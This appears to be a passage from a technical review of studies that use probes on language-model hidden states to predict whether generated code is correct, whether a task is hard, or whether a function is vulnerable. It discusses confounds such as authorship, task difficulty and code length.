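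### How PCA can miss what all pairs share

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and subtracting the incorrect program's state from the correct program's gave (1, 4), (1, −4), (1, 3) and (1, −3) for four pairs. The correct program is 1 higher on the first coordinate in every pair. The second coordinate, which might reflect code length, for example, differs by more, but the correct program is higher in two pairs and lower in the other two.

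The mean of the four differences is (1, 0). Centring subtracts it and leaves (0, 4), (0, −4), (0, 3) and (0, −3). All the remaining variation is in the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1). With either sign, a score based on that direction ranks the correct program first in two of the four pairs, which is no better than guessing. The direction (1, 0) would have ranked all four pairs correctly, but centring removed the differences' component along it.

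The main alternative is to use the mean difference as the direction:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(correctᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *h*(incorrectᵢ)

For paired programs this equals *d̄*, the vector that centring subtracts. In the example it is (1, 0). It already points from incorrect to correct, so it needs no sign rule. Marks and Tegmark used a version of it, called mass-mean probing, in *The Geometry of Truth* to find directions for true and false statements. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that if each pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas PCA returns the direction in which the differences vary most.

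Centring is only part of the problem, because PCA would still return (0, 1) in the example without it. The squares of the second coordinates add up to 50, while those of the first add up to only 4. But if the second coordinates were ten times smaller, making the differences (1, 0.4), (1, −0.4), (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), PCA would return (1, 0) without centring and (0, 1) with it.

Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing examples at random or by reversing the subtraction in every other pair. Half of the differences then have a first coordinate of 1 and half have −1, so the shared shift becomes variation that centring does not remove. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues describe no such step. Taken literally, their procedure can find a shared direction only if the distance between the two programs varies from pair to pair. For instance, if the correct program's first coordinate were 1 higher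 in some pairs and 5 higher in others, PCA could detect the variation along that coordinate.

The mean difference captures everything that differs on average between correct and incorrect programs, so other properties can dilute the correctness signal. For example, if the correct programs tend to be shorter, part of the vector will represent length. With PCA, the risk is instead that a stronger source of variation hides the signal.

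### Testing 576 configurations

The choice between PCA and the mean difference is one of several that the original experiment settled in a single way. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They tried both methods and read either the last token or the average over all tokens of the response. They also varied the prompt, the source of the fitting pairs, the benchmark and the model:

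2 methods × 2 reading locations × 3 fitting prompts × 2 test prompts × 3 sources of pairs × 2 benchmarks × 4 models = 576

The neutral prompt contains only the task and the code. The second prompt adds a question about how correct the code is. The third contains an instruction to write a correct or incorrect implementation, followed by a program of that kind. Because this instruction reveals the label, the researchers used the third prompt only for fitting. The models and the four-way choice were the same as in the first study.

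The mean difference did better than PCA on both benchmarks, while the better option for every other design choice depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the best configuration combined the mean difference with averaged hidden states and neutral prompts, and picked the correct program 71% to 77% of the time. Replacing the mean difference with PCA lowered accuracy to 62% to 66% for the three models that specialise in code. The best configuration's accuracy may be slightly too high because it was selected from 24 ways of building a direction from BigCodeBench pairs, but the same configuration came first for all four models.

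The best place to read the hidden state depended on the benchmark. With the mean difference and neutral prompts, the accuracy ranges were:

| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |

In the pooled results from the two benchmarks, the reading location seemed to account for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, because its effects on the two benchmarks were opposite and cancelled out. Anyone who tuned the method on HumanEval would choose the last token and lose about 20 points on BigCodeBench.

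Accuracy also depended on the prompt. The researchers fitted one set of directions on BigCodeBench with the prompt that asks about correctness, using the mean difference and the last token. Accuracy was 63% to 69% when the test prompt asked the same question and 37% to 55% when it was neutral. The original study had fitted with a neutral prompt and tested with the question.

Even the formatting of the prompt seems to affect the score. The original combination of PCA, last token and mixed prompts scored only 40% to 43% on BigCodeBench in the new study, compared with 50% to 56% in the old one, a drop of 8 to 17 points per model. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues say they could reproduce the published figures. But for their own experiments they used more structured prompts, for example with the model's chat format, while the first study had joined the pieces into plain text. That change is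 the most likely reason for the drop.

The source of the pairs had the largest effect on BigCodeBench, where it accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy. Averaged over all configurations, accuracy was 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with pairs from MBPP+ and 22% with the synthetic tasks, which is about chance. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 50%, 43% and 42%. The source accounted for only 18% of the variation there, while the choice of model accounted for 40%.

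The 22% is an average over configurations fitted on the synthetic tasks. Their individual results ranged from about 10% to 36%, so some of them, like the original study's direction for Qwen, systematically favoured the wrong programs.

### Pairs that differ only in the bug

The two programs in an ordinary pair differ in much more than the bug. In the earlier example of adding up odd numbers in even positions, the reference solution is a one-line expression, while the faulty program uses a loop, other variable names and a different test for oddness. The direction could reflect any of these differences. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues expected that removing them would give a better direction.

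They started from correct solutions and introduced one fault at a time, using 20 kinds of small edit. Some edits changed *a* + *b* to *a* − *b*, and others deleted a statement or made a function return nothing. They matched the edits to the data types so that programs would not crash from subtracting one piece of text from another. They then ran the tests on every edited copy and kept those that failed, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

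They then fitted directions on pairs of an original program and a faulty copy. The mean-difference direction separated originals from faulty copies with an average accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench tasks held out from the fitting and 71.6% on HumanEval. Both averages are over models, prompts and reading locations. Guessing would score 50%, because the test has one faulty copy per task.

The researchers next used the same directions to choose among four independent attempts. On BigCodeBench, accuracy was 19.6%, below chance and far below the 56.7% for directions fitted on the ordinary pairs. On HumanEval, accuracy fell much less, from 52.8% to 47.6%.

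The 83.3% and 56.7% accuracies are closer than they look, because the first is for choosing between two programs and the second is for choosing among four, which is harder. A score that ranked the correct program higher in 83.3% of pairs would pick it out of four 0.833³ = 58% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. So the direction fitted on faulty copies does about as well on its own task as the ordinary direction does on the four-way choice, but its performance doesn't carry over.

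Part of the failure on BigCodeBench comes from using the layer that best separates originals from faulty copies, which is a poor layer for comparing independent attempts. Choosing the layer on ordinary BigCodeBench questions instead raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even the layer that turned out best reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary direction.

More data didn't help with the four-way choice either. Fitting on every faulty copy, instead of one per task, raised accuracy on held-out copies to 85.9% but left four-way accuracy at 19.1%, or 20.0% with PCA.

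On BigCodeBench, a direction found from pairs that isolate the bug does not work on independent attempts. It should if the model had one general correctness direction, because such pairs should be a good way to find it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself involves a different property from judging independent attempts. A "correctness direction" is therefore specific to the kind of pairs that produced it, the prompt, and where the activations are read.

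A narrower explanation, which the researchers also raise, is that their edits follow fixed rules and may not resemble the mistakes models make. A model that misunderstands a task tends to write a coherent program for the wrong task, whereas a random edit leaves a visible oddity in an otherwise sensible program. A better experiment would pair a model's own faulty program with a minimal repair of it. For a thesis, Klassert produced such repairs to locate faulty lines but did not use them to fit a correctness direction.

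### Correctness or authorship?

In the four-way choice, the correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution and the three wrong ones are written by language models. The ordinary pairs used to fit the direction also consist of a correct reference solution and a wrong program written by a language model. A direction that only detected whether a language model had written the program could therefore score 100% without carrying any information about bugs.

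This objection is an inference from the design of the two studies, and neither tests it directly. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues mention style among the incidental differences a direction could pick up. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that where the candidates came from might explain why some of their results diverge.

The probabilities that the models assign to a program depend strongly on its origin. On BigCodeBench, the reference solution had the highest average log-likelihood of the four programs only 5% to 6% of the time, about a fifth of the 25% expected by chance. Other models' code is therefore more predictable to the four models than the reference solutions are. Picking the least predictable program would probably identify the reference solution more often than guessing would. The reference solution ranks second, third or last in the remaining 95% or so of questions, so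 it would rank last about 32% of the time if those places were equally likely, and more often if it tends towards the bottom.

The table gives the accuracy of the mean difference in the four-way choice for different fitting pairs, again averaged over the other settings. In the last two rows, the pairs come from the same benchmark as the test.

| Fitting pairs | Correct program | Incorrect program | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
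|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | Reference | Models' failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| MBPP+ | Reference | GPT-4's failed attempts | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Synthetic tasks | Written by Llama 3.2 | Written by Llama 3.2 | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Single faults | Reference | Edited copy of the reference | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Single faults and rewrites | Reference | Edited copies, some rewritten by Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.0% | 48.5% |

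On BigCodeBench, the first two rows fit the authorship explanation well. Accuracy is above chance when the fitting pairs match a reference solution with a model's independent attempt, as the test pairs do. It is below chance for the synthetic tasks and the single faults, where both programs in a pair have the same origin. Other differences could also contribute, such as the synthetic directions using only five tasks.

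Predictability might also explain why the single-fault direction does worse than guessing. A random edit usually makes code less predictable, so the correct program in a single-fault pair is usually the more predictable one. In BigCodeBench's four-way choice, the correct program is usually less predictable than at least one of the others. A direction that tracked predictability would therefore do well on the single-fault pairs and badly on the four-way choice, which matches the data. A researcher could test this conjecture by measuring how closely the direction's scores follow log-likelihood.

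HumanEval gives the best evidence that authorship does not fully explain the results. The two programs in each single-fault pair there do not differ in authorship, yet the direction fitted on these pairs picks the reference solution 47.6% of the time, almost as often as the ordinary direction. Predictability is not an obvious explanation either, because the reference solution had the highest log-likelihood in 21% to 37% of HumanEval questions, which is close to chance. The direction seems to capture something about the faults themselves that also helps it reject the wrong answers, perhaps because the small models that wrote those answers made cruder mistakes.

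The last row of the table is also evidence against a pure authorship effect. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B rewrite the faulty copies without changing their behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, and kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way. These pairs compare a reference solution with code that a model has reworded, much as the four-way choice does. Adding them left accuracy on BigCodeBench at about 19%, whereas it should have risen if authorship were all that mattered. The rewrites start from the reference solution, though, so they probably show less of a model's style than an independent attempt would.

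The most direct way to rule out authorship is to compare programs by the same author. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues did this when they used the direction to rank ten attempts by a single model, which a later section covers. On BigCodeBench, the top-ranked attempt passed the tests slightly less often than a randomly chosen one for all four models. The gaps were three to eight tasks out of 367, too small to show that the direction does harm. But the same directions had scored 50% to 56% on the same tasks in the four-way choice, and here they showed no advantage over random choice. On HumanEval the results were mixed, with a gain of 21 points over random choice for Qwen and a loss of 13 for OpenCoder.

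Campos and colleagues also kept the model that wrote the programs constant, fitting the PCA direction on correct and incorrect solutions by the same model. They did this for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On LiveCodeBench, the AUC over programs from all tasks was 0.84 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.77 for gpt-oss. On BigCodeBench, it was 0.59 and 0.61. For Qwen3-Coder, the direction's AUC was 0.80 in a new programming language, compared with 0.81 in the language used for fitting, while a logistic regression probe's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.79. For gpt-oss, the direction's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

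Problem difficulty affects these figures, even though the pairs used to fit the direction exclude it. Subtraction cancels the task part of the hidden state when the direction is computed, but a new program's score still includes the projection of its whole hidden state, with the task part. That part cancels again only if the two programs being compared belong to the same task. In within-task comparisons with a change of programming language, all the methods that Campos and colleagues tested had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.64, so the correct program scored higher in about six pairs out of ten.

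When the language stayed the same, the trained methods did better for gpt-oss, with within-task AUCs of 0.69 to 0.78. Neither authorship nor difficulty can account for these AUCs, so at least one model's hidden states distinguish its own correct programs from its incorrect ones. The signal is weaker than one would expect from the four-way results, because picking the correct program out of four 75% of the time corresponds to ranking about 91% of pairs correctly, again assuming independent comparisons.

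## Predicting failure before any code is written

A probe can predict whether a program will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. Di Cicco's probe, which reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, did about as well on LiveCodeBench as Klassert's probes, which read them at the end of the code.

### One state and one attempt per task

Di Cicco used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 36 layers and 2,560 coordinates per hidden state. The model made one attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and passed 178. For every task, Di Cicco recorded the last prompt token's hidden state in layers 29 to 36.

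The classifier first puts all coordinates on the same scale. It then compresses them with PCA, keeping enough components to preserve 95% of the variance, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The two settings left to choose are the layer and the strength of the penalty.

Nested cross-validation chooses the layer and penalty without using the test tasks. An outer loop sets aside a random fifth of the tasks, about 89, for testing. An inner loop splits the other 355 into five parts. For each of the 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalties, it trains a probe on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for scoring. A probe with the best combination is then trained on all 355 tasks and scored once on the 89.

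Di Cicco repeated the procedure for 50 random splits and got a mean AUC of 0.881. Layer 30 performed best most often, in 16 of the 50 splits, but the layers hardly differed.

The paper's margin of ±0.008 describes how much the mean depends on the random splits. All 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so a new set of tasks could change the result by more than that. A standard approximation for the sampling error of an AUC gives about ±0.03 for this many tasks.

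### Taking prompt length out of the hidden state

A logistic regression that knew only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUC of 0.657. The probe could therefore owe some of its success to prompt length. To find out how much, Di Cicco used residualization, which subtracts from each coordinate the part that length can predict. For task *i* and coordinate *j*, the regression is

*h*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ · *n*ᵢ + *r*ᵢⱼ

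where *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The constants *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are those that make the sum of the squared residuals *r*ᵢⱼ as small as possible over the training tasks. Suppose that *a*ⱼ is 0.2 and *b*ⱼ is 0.001. For a prompt of 500 tokens the regression predicts 0.7, so a coordinate of 0.9 leaves a residual of 0.2. The new probe sees only the residuals.

Removing length lowered the probe's AUC by 4 points, to 0.842. Using more flexible models did not make length a better predictor. A random forest, a gradient boosting model and a small neural network all scored between 0.64 and 0.66 when given length alone.

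Length is a crude measure of a task, though. The residuals still contain whatever the state represents about the task's topic, required algorithm and input limits, any of which could indicate that the task is hard.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They also probed the end of the prompt on LiveCodeBench, and counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for prompt length. But a classifier given only the prompt's words, with more weight on rare ones, reached 0.86, which cut the probe's lead from 0.27 to 0.05. Di Cicco did not try a word-based classifier, which might have removed much of the probe's lead there too.

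### Too few repairs to study

Di Cicco also asked whether the change in a model's hidden state when it tries to fix a failed program shows if the fix will work. After each failure, the model received the task, its faulty program and the error output. It had up to four more attempts.

Only 20 of the 266 failed tasks recovered, 14 of them on the first repair attempt. Fourteen examples are far too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so Di Cicco reports a null result and draws no conclusion about whether such a signal exists.

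The repair data suggest that the outcome depends a lot on the task. The model passed 40% of tasks on the first attempt but only 5% of the remaining ones on the second, even though it was given the error output. Some of these failures may not be bugs in the usual sense, because each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens and a task that needed a longer answer could fail every time.

### Thousands of versions of the same prompt

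*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) also covers probes at the last prompt token, but each probe deals with many versions of a single task. The tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark with two sets of tests for every task. One set checks that the program works, and the other checks that it avoids a particular weakness.

Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 small edits to every token of every prompt. Six changed one character, six changed three characters and six replaced the token with a similar one. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, so each task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a given prompt nearly always led to the same result.

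Changing a single character in a task description could be enough to make the generated program insecure. In one task, the model had to write a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, DeepSeek Coder 33B left out the check that stops files from being written outside that folder.

The table gives the percentage of programs that worked, followed by the percentage that both worked and were secure, for the unedited prompts.

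| Language | Code Llama 70B | DeepSeek Coder 33B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

The effect of the edits also varied by language. Edits changed the outcome of many tasks in Python and fewer in Go, but only a small share of the edits to each Python task changed the result, compared with a large share for the affected Go tasks.

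Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, task and label in which at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome. The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models, both for predicting whether code would work and for predicting whether it would be working and secure. They report AUCs by type of weakness but average them over the five languages, so the results do not show whether the probes work better in Python than in C.

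Weaknesses in handling outside input, such as SQL injection, were easier to predict than weaknesses that depend on choosing a safe setting, such as a strong encryption algorithm or a long enough key. For predicting whether code would both work and be secure, the mean AUC was 0.753 for input handling (range 0.64 to 0.86) and 0.674 for safe settings (range 0.58 to 0.76). The gap was smaller for predicting only whether the code would work (0.731 and 0.675).

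Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles on the overall shape of a function before it starts writing, including whether there will be a validation step, but picks a key size only when it reaches that point. Two exceptions fit this idea. The most predictable of the weaknesses involving safe settings was a misuse of AES encryption, which takes several statements to fix. The least predictable of the input weaknesses was XPath injection, where the fix changes only the query string and its arguments.

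The evidence for the two groups is still weak. The researchers sorted the weaknesses by hand, and if they did so after seeing the AUCs, their p-value of 0.009 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They propose to test the idea with probes that run while the model writes, which should predict the safe settings better.

Each probe deals with one task, so an AUC of 0.70 cannot come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, but it could come from recognising which token was edited. The researchers tested each probe on a random fifth of the edited prompts, so edits to the same token usually ended up in both the training and the test data. If editing a certain token tends to break the program, the probe can learn to detect edits to that token. This shortcut is limited because, for most tokens, only a few of the 18 edits changed the outcome. Holding out all the edits to a token together would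 show how much the shortcut contributes to the AUC.

### How a hard task can pass for a bug

A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any code exists, can at most predict that a bug is likely. When a model samples its tokens, the same prompt can lead to correct programs on some attempts and incorrect ones on others. All these attempts start from the same hidden state, so the probe gives them the same score.

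Such a probe can still have a high AUC. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of 100 tasks, and 90% of the programs pass on the 50 easy tasks but only 10% pass on the 50 hard ones. A score based only on task difficulty would be 1 for every program written for an easy task and 0 for every program written for a hard one.

In total, 500 programs pass and 500 fail, which makes 250,000 pairs of one passing and one failing program:

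| Passing program from | Failing program from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 450 × 450 = 202,500 | Right |
| Easy task | Easy task | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUC is (202,500 + 22,500) / 250,000 = 0.90. Within any one task, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50 and the score can't help a developer choose between two programs for that task.

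*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with the same numbers. A coding agent solved one task from Django, a Python web framework, in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring each attempt by its task's failure rate gives an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts and 0.50 within each task.

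Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relationship in a formula:

AUC(pooled) = *λ* · AUC(within tasks) + (1 − *λ*) · AUC(between tasks)

Here *λ* is the share of pairs in which both programs belong to the same task. In the example, each task contributes 9 × 1 = 9 such pairs, so there are 900 in all and *λ* is 0.0036. The pooled AUC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between tasks. With one attempt per task, as in Di Cicco's study, *λ* is 0, so an AUC of 0.881 from such data cannot show that the probe detects anything specific to a particular attempt.

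For mathematics problems, Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the hidden states at the fourth token of the model's reasoning. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, close to the published figure. When he tested the same probe on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, comparing only attempts at the same problem, the AUC fell to 0.496, which is about chance. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better than chance from about the 32nd token, with an AUC of 0.556.

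Probes on finished code may also get much of their score from problem difficulty. The table gives Klassert's AUCs on LiveCodeBench for a probe at the first token of the response and one at the last token of the code.

| Model | First token of the response | Last token of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.86 |

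Having the whole program adds only 4 to 9 points. That gain may not come from bugs, because the program can also indicate how hard the task is, for instance through its length.

### Which studies rule difficulty out

The most direct remedy is a within-task comparison. Miglani and colleagues use one for diffusion language models, and in their follow-up experiments they also remove the task from the hidden states. For each task they compute the mean state over all attempts and subtract it:

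*h*′(attempt) = *h*(attempt) − mean of *h* over all attempts at that task

Like subtracting paired programs, this removes the effect of task difficulty before they compute a direction. Their AUCs may still be a little too high, because they chose the best layer using the same scores they report.

Within-task comparisons work only for tasks with both passing and failing attempts, and many tasks have only one kind. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed two sets of coding-agent runs with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. Results were mixed on 41% of the tasks for one model and 35% for the other, so a within-task AUC leaves out the remaining tasks.

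When there is only one attempt per task, the alternative is a difficulty baseline, a second classifier that uses information about the task but not the attempt. A classifier that uses the hidden states then has to outperform it. Prompt length is a weak baseline, the words of the prompt are a better one, and the pass rate of other attempts at the task, if there are any, is better still. Bulut used this pass rate to score 192,315 mathematics answers by DeepSeek-R1, mostly with just one other attempt available, and got an AUC of 0.873 without using the question or the answer.

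| Study | What it compares | Control for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues, Vu and colleagues | Programs for many tasks | Partial: classifiers that read the finished code |
| Klassert | Programs for many tasks | None |
| Di Cicco | One program for each task | Partial: prompt length |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Tasks | Partial: prompt length and words |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | Versions of one prompt | One task per probe |
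| Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues | Programs for the same task | Within-task choice |
| Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues | Programs for the same task | Within-task choice |
| Campos and colleagues | Both | Within-task AUC |
| Miglani and colleagues | Programs for the same task | Within-task AUC |

The studies with the highest AUCs for predicting test results have the weakest controls. Campos and colleagues found that probes trained on either LiveCodeBench or BigCodeBench kept much of their usefulness on the other. They attribute this largely to the probes detecting problems that the model tends to fail.

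### What a difficulty signal is good for

A developer often has to decide what to do with a task before there is any code to judge. A probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt can help, since it runs before the model generates any code. A task with a low predicted chance of success could go to a stronger model or to a person.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. They trained a probe for each of five options: two small models, and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. A router then picked the option with the best balance between predicted success and cost. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort and cost about 70% less. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the saving was 37%.

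Knowing which tasks are hard can also help an agent solve more tasks within a fixed budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a coding agent with a budget of two million tokens. The agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, and about 167 when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they used. This ranking used past results instead of hidden states and required knowing each task's average token use in advance, so a probe on new tasks would probably gain less.

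How difficult a task is depends on the model attempting it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same hidden states to predict both how difficult competition problems were for school students and how often the model itself solved them. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates. A probe trained for one model may therefore misjudge which tasks another will fail.

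Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the signal remained in a form the linear probe could not use. On LiveCodeBench, the linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

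## Detecting security vulnerabilities from activations

A program can pass every functional test and still be open to attack. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, more than a third of Qwen3-Coder-30B's working Python programs had a security flaw, as did more than half of DeepSeek Coder 33B's working C programs.

A vulnerability can come from a single coding choice. A function that looks up a user in a database might paste the name into an SQL query or pass it to the database separately. Both versions work for ordinary names, but if someone enters SQL commands instead of a name, the first version will run them. In other programs the flaw is a missing check, such as one that stops an archive from writing files outside the folder it is extracted into.

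A vulnerable function and its secure version can therefore be almost identical. Most researchers train and test probes on such pairs, taken from security fixes in open-source projects. The labels are noisy. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites one audit that found 20% to 71% of labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. Another audit found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which a probe cannot detect from the function alone.

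### Training on four weakness types and testing on others

Wiryadi trained a linear probe for each of five open models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, DeepSeek Coder 33B, Devstral Small and Llama 3.1 8B. The training pairs covered four types of weakness in Python code: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In all four, a program passes outside input to something sensitive, such as a system command or a web page, without first making it safe.

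To get one vector per function, Wiryadi tried averaging the tokens' hidden states, using only the last token's, and max pooling, which keeps each coordinate's largest value across the tokens. Max pooling worked best for four of the five models, and a variant with a sliding window of 16 tokens worked best for the fifth. This makes sense if the signal is concentrated in a few tokens, because max pooling keeps an unusually high value at one token in 500, while averaging divides its effect by 500.

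The probes reached AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on 152 functions from repositories outside the training data. With a threshold of 0.5, they classified 72% to 77% of the functions correctly.

Wiryadi then tested the same probes, without retraining, on publicly disclosed Python vulnerabilities from the PatchEval benchmark. Of the 234 that belong to none of the four vulnerability types used in training, developers fixed 147 by changing a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61% to 67% of these 147 cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek Coder runs from 53% to 69%.

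The probes therefore learned something from injection flaws that carries over weakly to other flaws. But the test only compares a function with its own fix, and Wiryadi has not yet found a threshold for deciding whether a single function has an unfamiliar type of flaw. The method may also fail outside Python. In preliminary runs on weakness types that occur mostly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance, and Wiryadi could not tell whether the language, the small sample or the type of flaw caused this.

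### How much of the signal is added code?

Security fixes usually add code, so a probe could correctly rank the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function just by detecting which is longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They trained linear probes on the average hidden state of each function and tested them on functions from different projects. For comparison, they trained a word-based classifier on the code, like the one Lugoloobi and colleagues used on prompts.

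The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method scored the vulnerable version higher. The probe figures cover 67 models, most with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters.

| Pairs | Linear probe | Word-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5% | 78% (median) | 64% |
| 125 pairs in which the fix removed code | 55% (median) | 45% |

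The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that always called the shorter function vulnerable outperformed every probe. The second row is more informative than the first because length is of little use when the two versions are about equally long. The words in the code account for only part of the probes' success, and the hidden states add about 14 points.

The probes nearly fail on the 125 pairs in which the fix removes code. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on code that a fix adds. A probe might learn to recognise protective code, such as an array bounds check, and so detect nothing when the fix deletes a dangerous line. But the probes were trained on all the pairs, so they may also have learned to classify the shorter function as the vulnerable one. In these 125 pairs the shorter function is the fixed one, so this tendency would lower the score and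 could cancel out a real signal. Training only on pairs of equal length would help to separate the two explanations.

Function length may also explain Wiryadi's results, because the maximum score over a function's tokens tends to rise as the function gets longer. Wiryadi's main comparison is with prompting the same models, which a later section covers, rather than with a rule based on length.

### Comparing two versions is easier than judging one

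*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that code models represent vulnerability in a "relational" form, meaning that their hidden states make it possible to tell which of two versions of a function is riskier, but not whether a single function is vulnerable.

They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their main dataset contains 1,618 pairs of C functions from before and after a security fix. At each layer, they computed the mean difference between vulnerable and fixed versions, *d*, and counted how many test pairs satisfied

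( *h*(vulnerable) − *h*(fixed) ) · *d* > 0

For Qwen2.5 7B, 87% to 88% of pairs did so at most layers, falling to 70% at the last one. The other models and two other datasets gave similar results. When Melo and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to classify single functions, its AUC peaked at 0.65, and a small neural network did no better.

A made-up example shows how both results can come from the same scores. Suppose a vulnerability raises a function's score by 0.5, but scores vary much more between functions:

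| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | 5.5 | 5 |
| D | 7.5 | 7 |

Each vulnerable version scores higher than its own fix. Across all 16 pairings of a vulnerable version with a fixed one, however, the vulnerable version scores higher in only 10, an AUC of 0.63. No threshold classifies more than five of the eight versions correctly. A score of 3.5 could come from the vulnerable version of B or from a safe function that happens to score high.

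The same arithmetic applies to any weak signal among larger differences and doesn't require models to represent vulnerabilities in a special way. Each model read one version at a time, so its hidden states could not contain a comparison with the other version. The researchers made that comparison by subtracting one state from the other, so "weak" may describe the signal better than "relational".

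The two tests also treated the hidden states differently. Melo and colleagues computed the direction from the full states, but for the probe they first reduced the states to 50 components, which kept 61% of the variance. A small fix may change parts of the state that this reduction discards. Doubling the number of components changed the AUC by less than 0.01, so the loss may be minor, but a probe on the full states would have been a fairer comparison.

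Length could explain some of the probe's success on pairs here too. In Melo and colleagues' main dataset, the vulnerable versions are 20% longer on average, whereas in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data they are usually shorter. When Melo and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that length predicts, the probe's AUC on single functions hardly changed. But they give no figures for this control on the paired test, where they mainly needed it and where the reported accuracy is much higher.

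Melo and colleagues also computed a direction from one family of flaws, such as memory errors, and tested it on another, such as information leaks. It ranked 84% of pairs correctly on average, and 70% to 75% when injection flaws were involved. This may show that different vulnerabilities have something in common, but a direction that only distinguished code before an edit from code after it would transfer just as well. They acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test on edits unrelated to security, but the one suitable dataset they found, for C++, has only 16 examples.

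### Probes that do classify single functions

Wiryadi's AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 are also for single functions, so a linear probe can sometimes do much better than 0.65. His training and test functions covered only four related weakness types in Python, and the signal is easier to detect when the code varies less.

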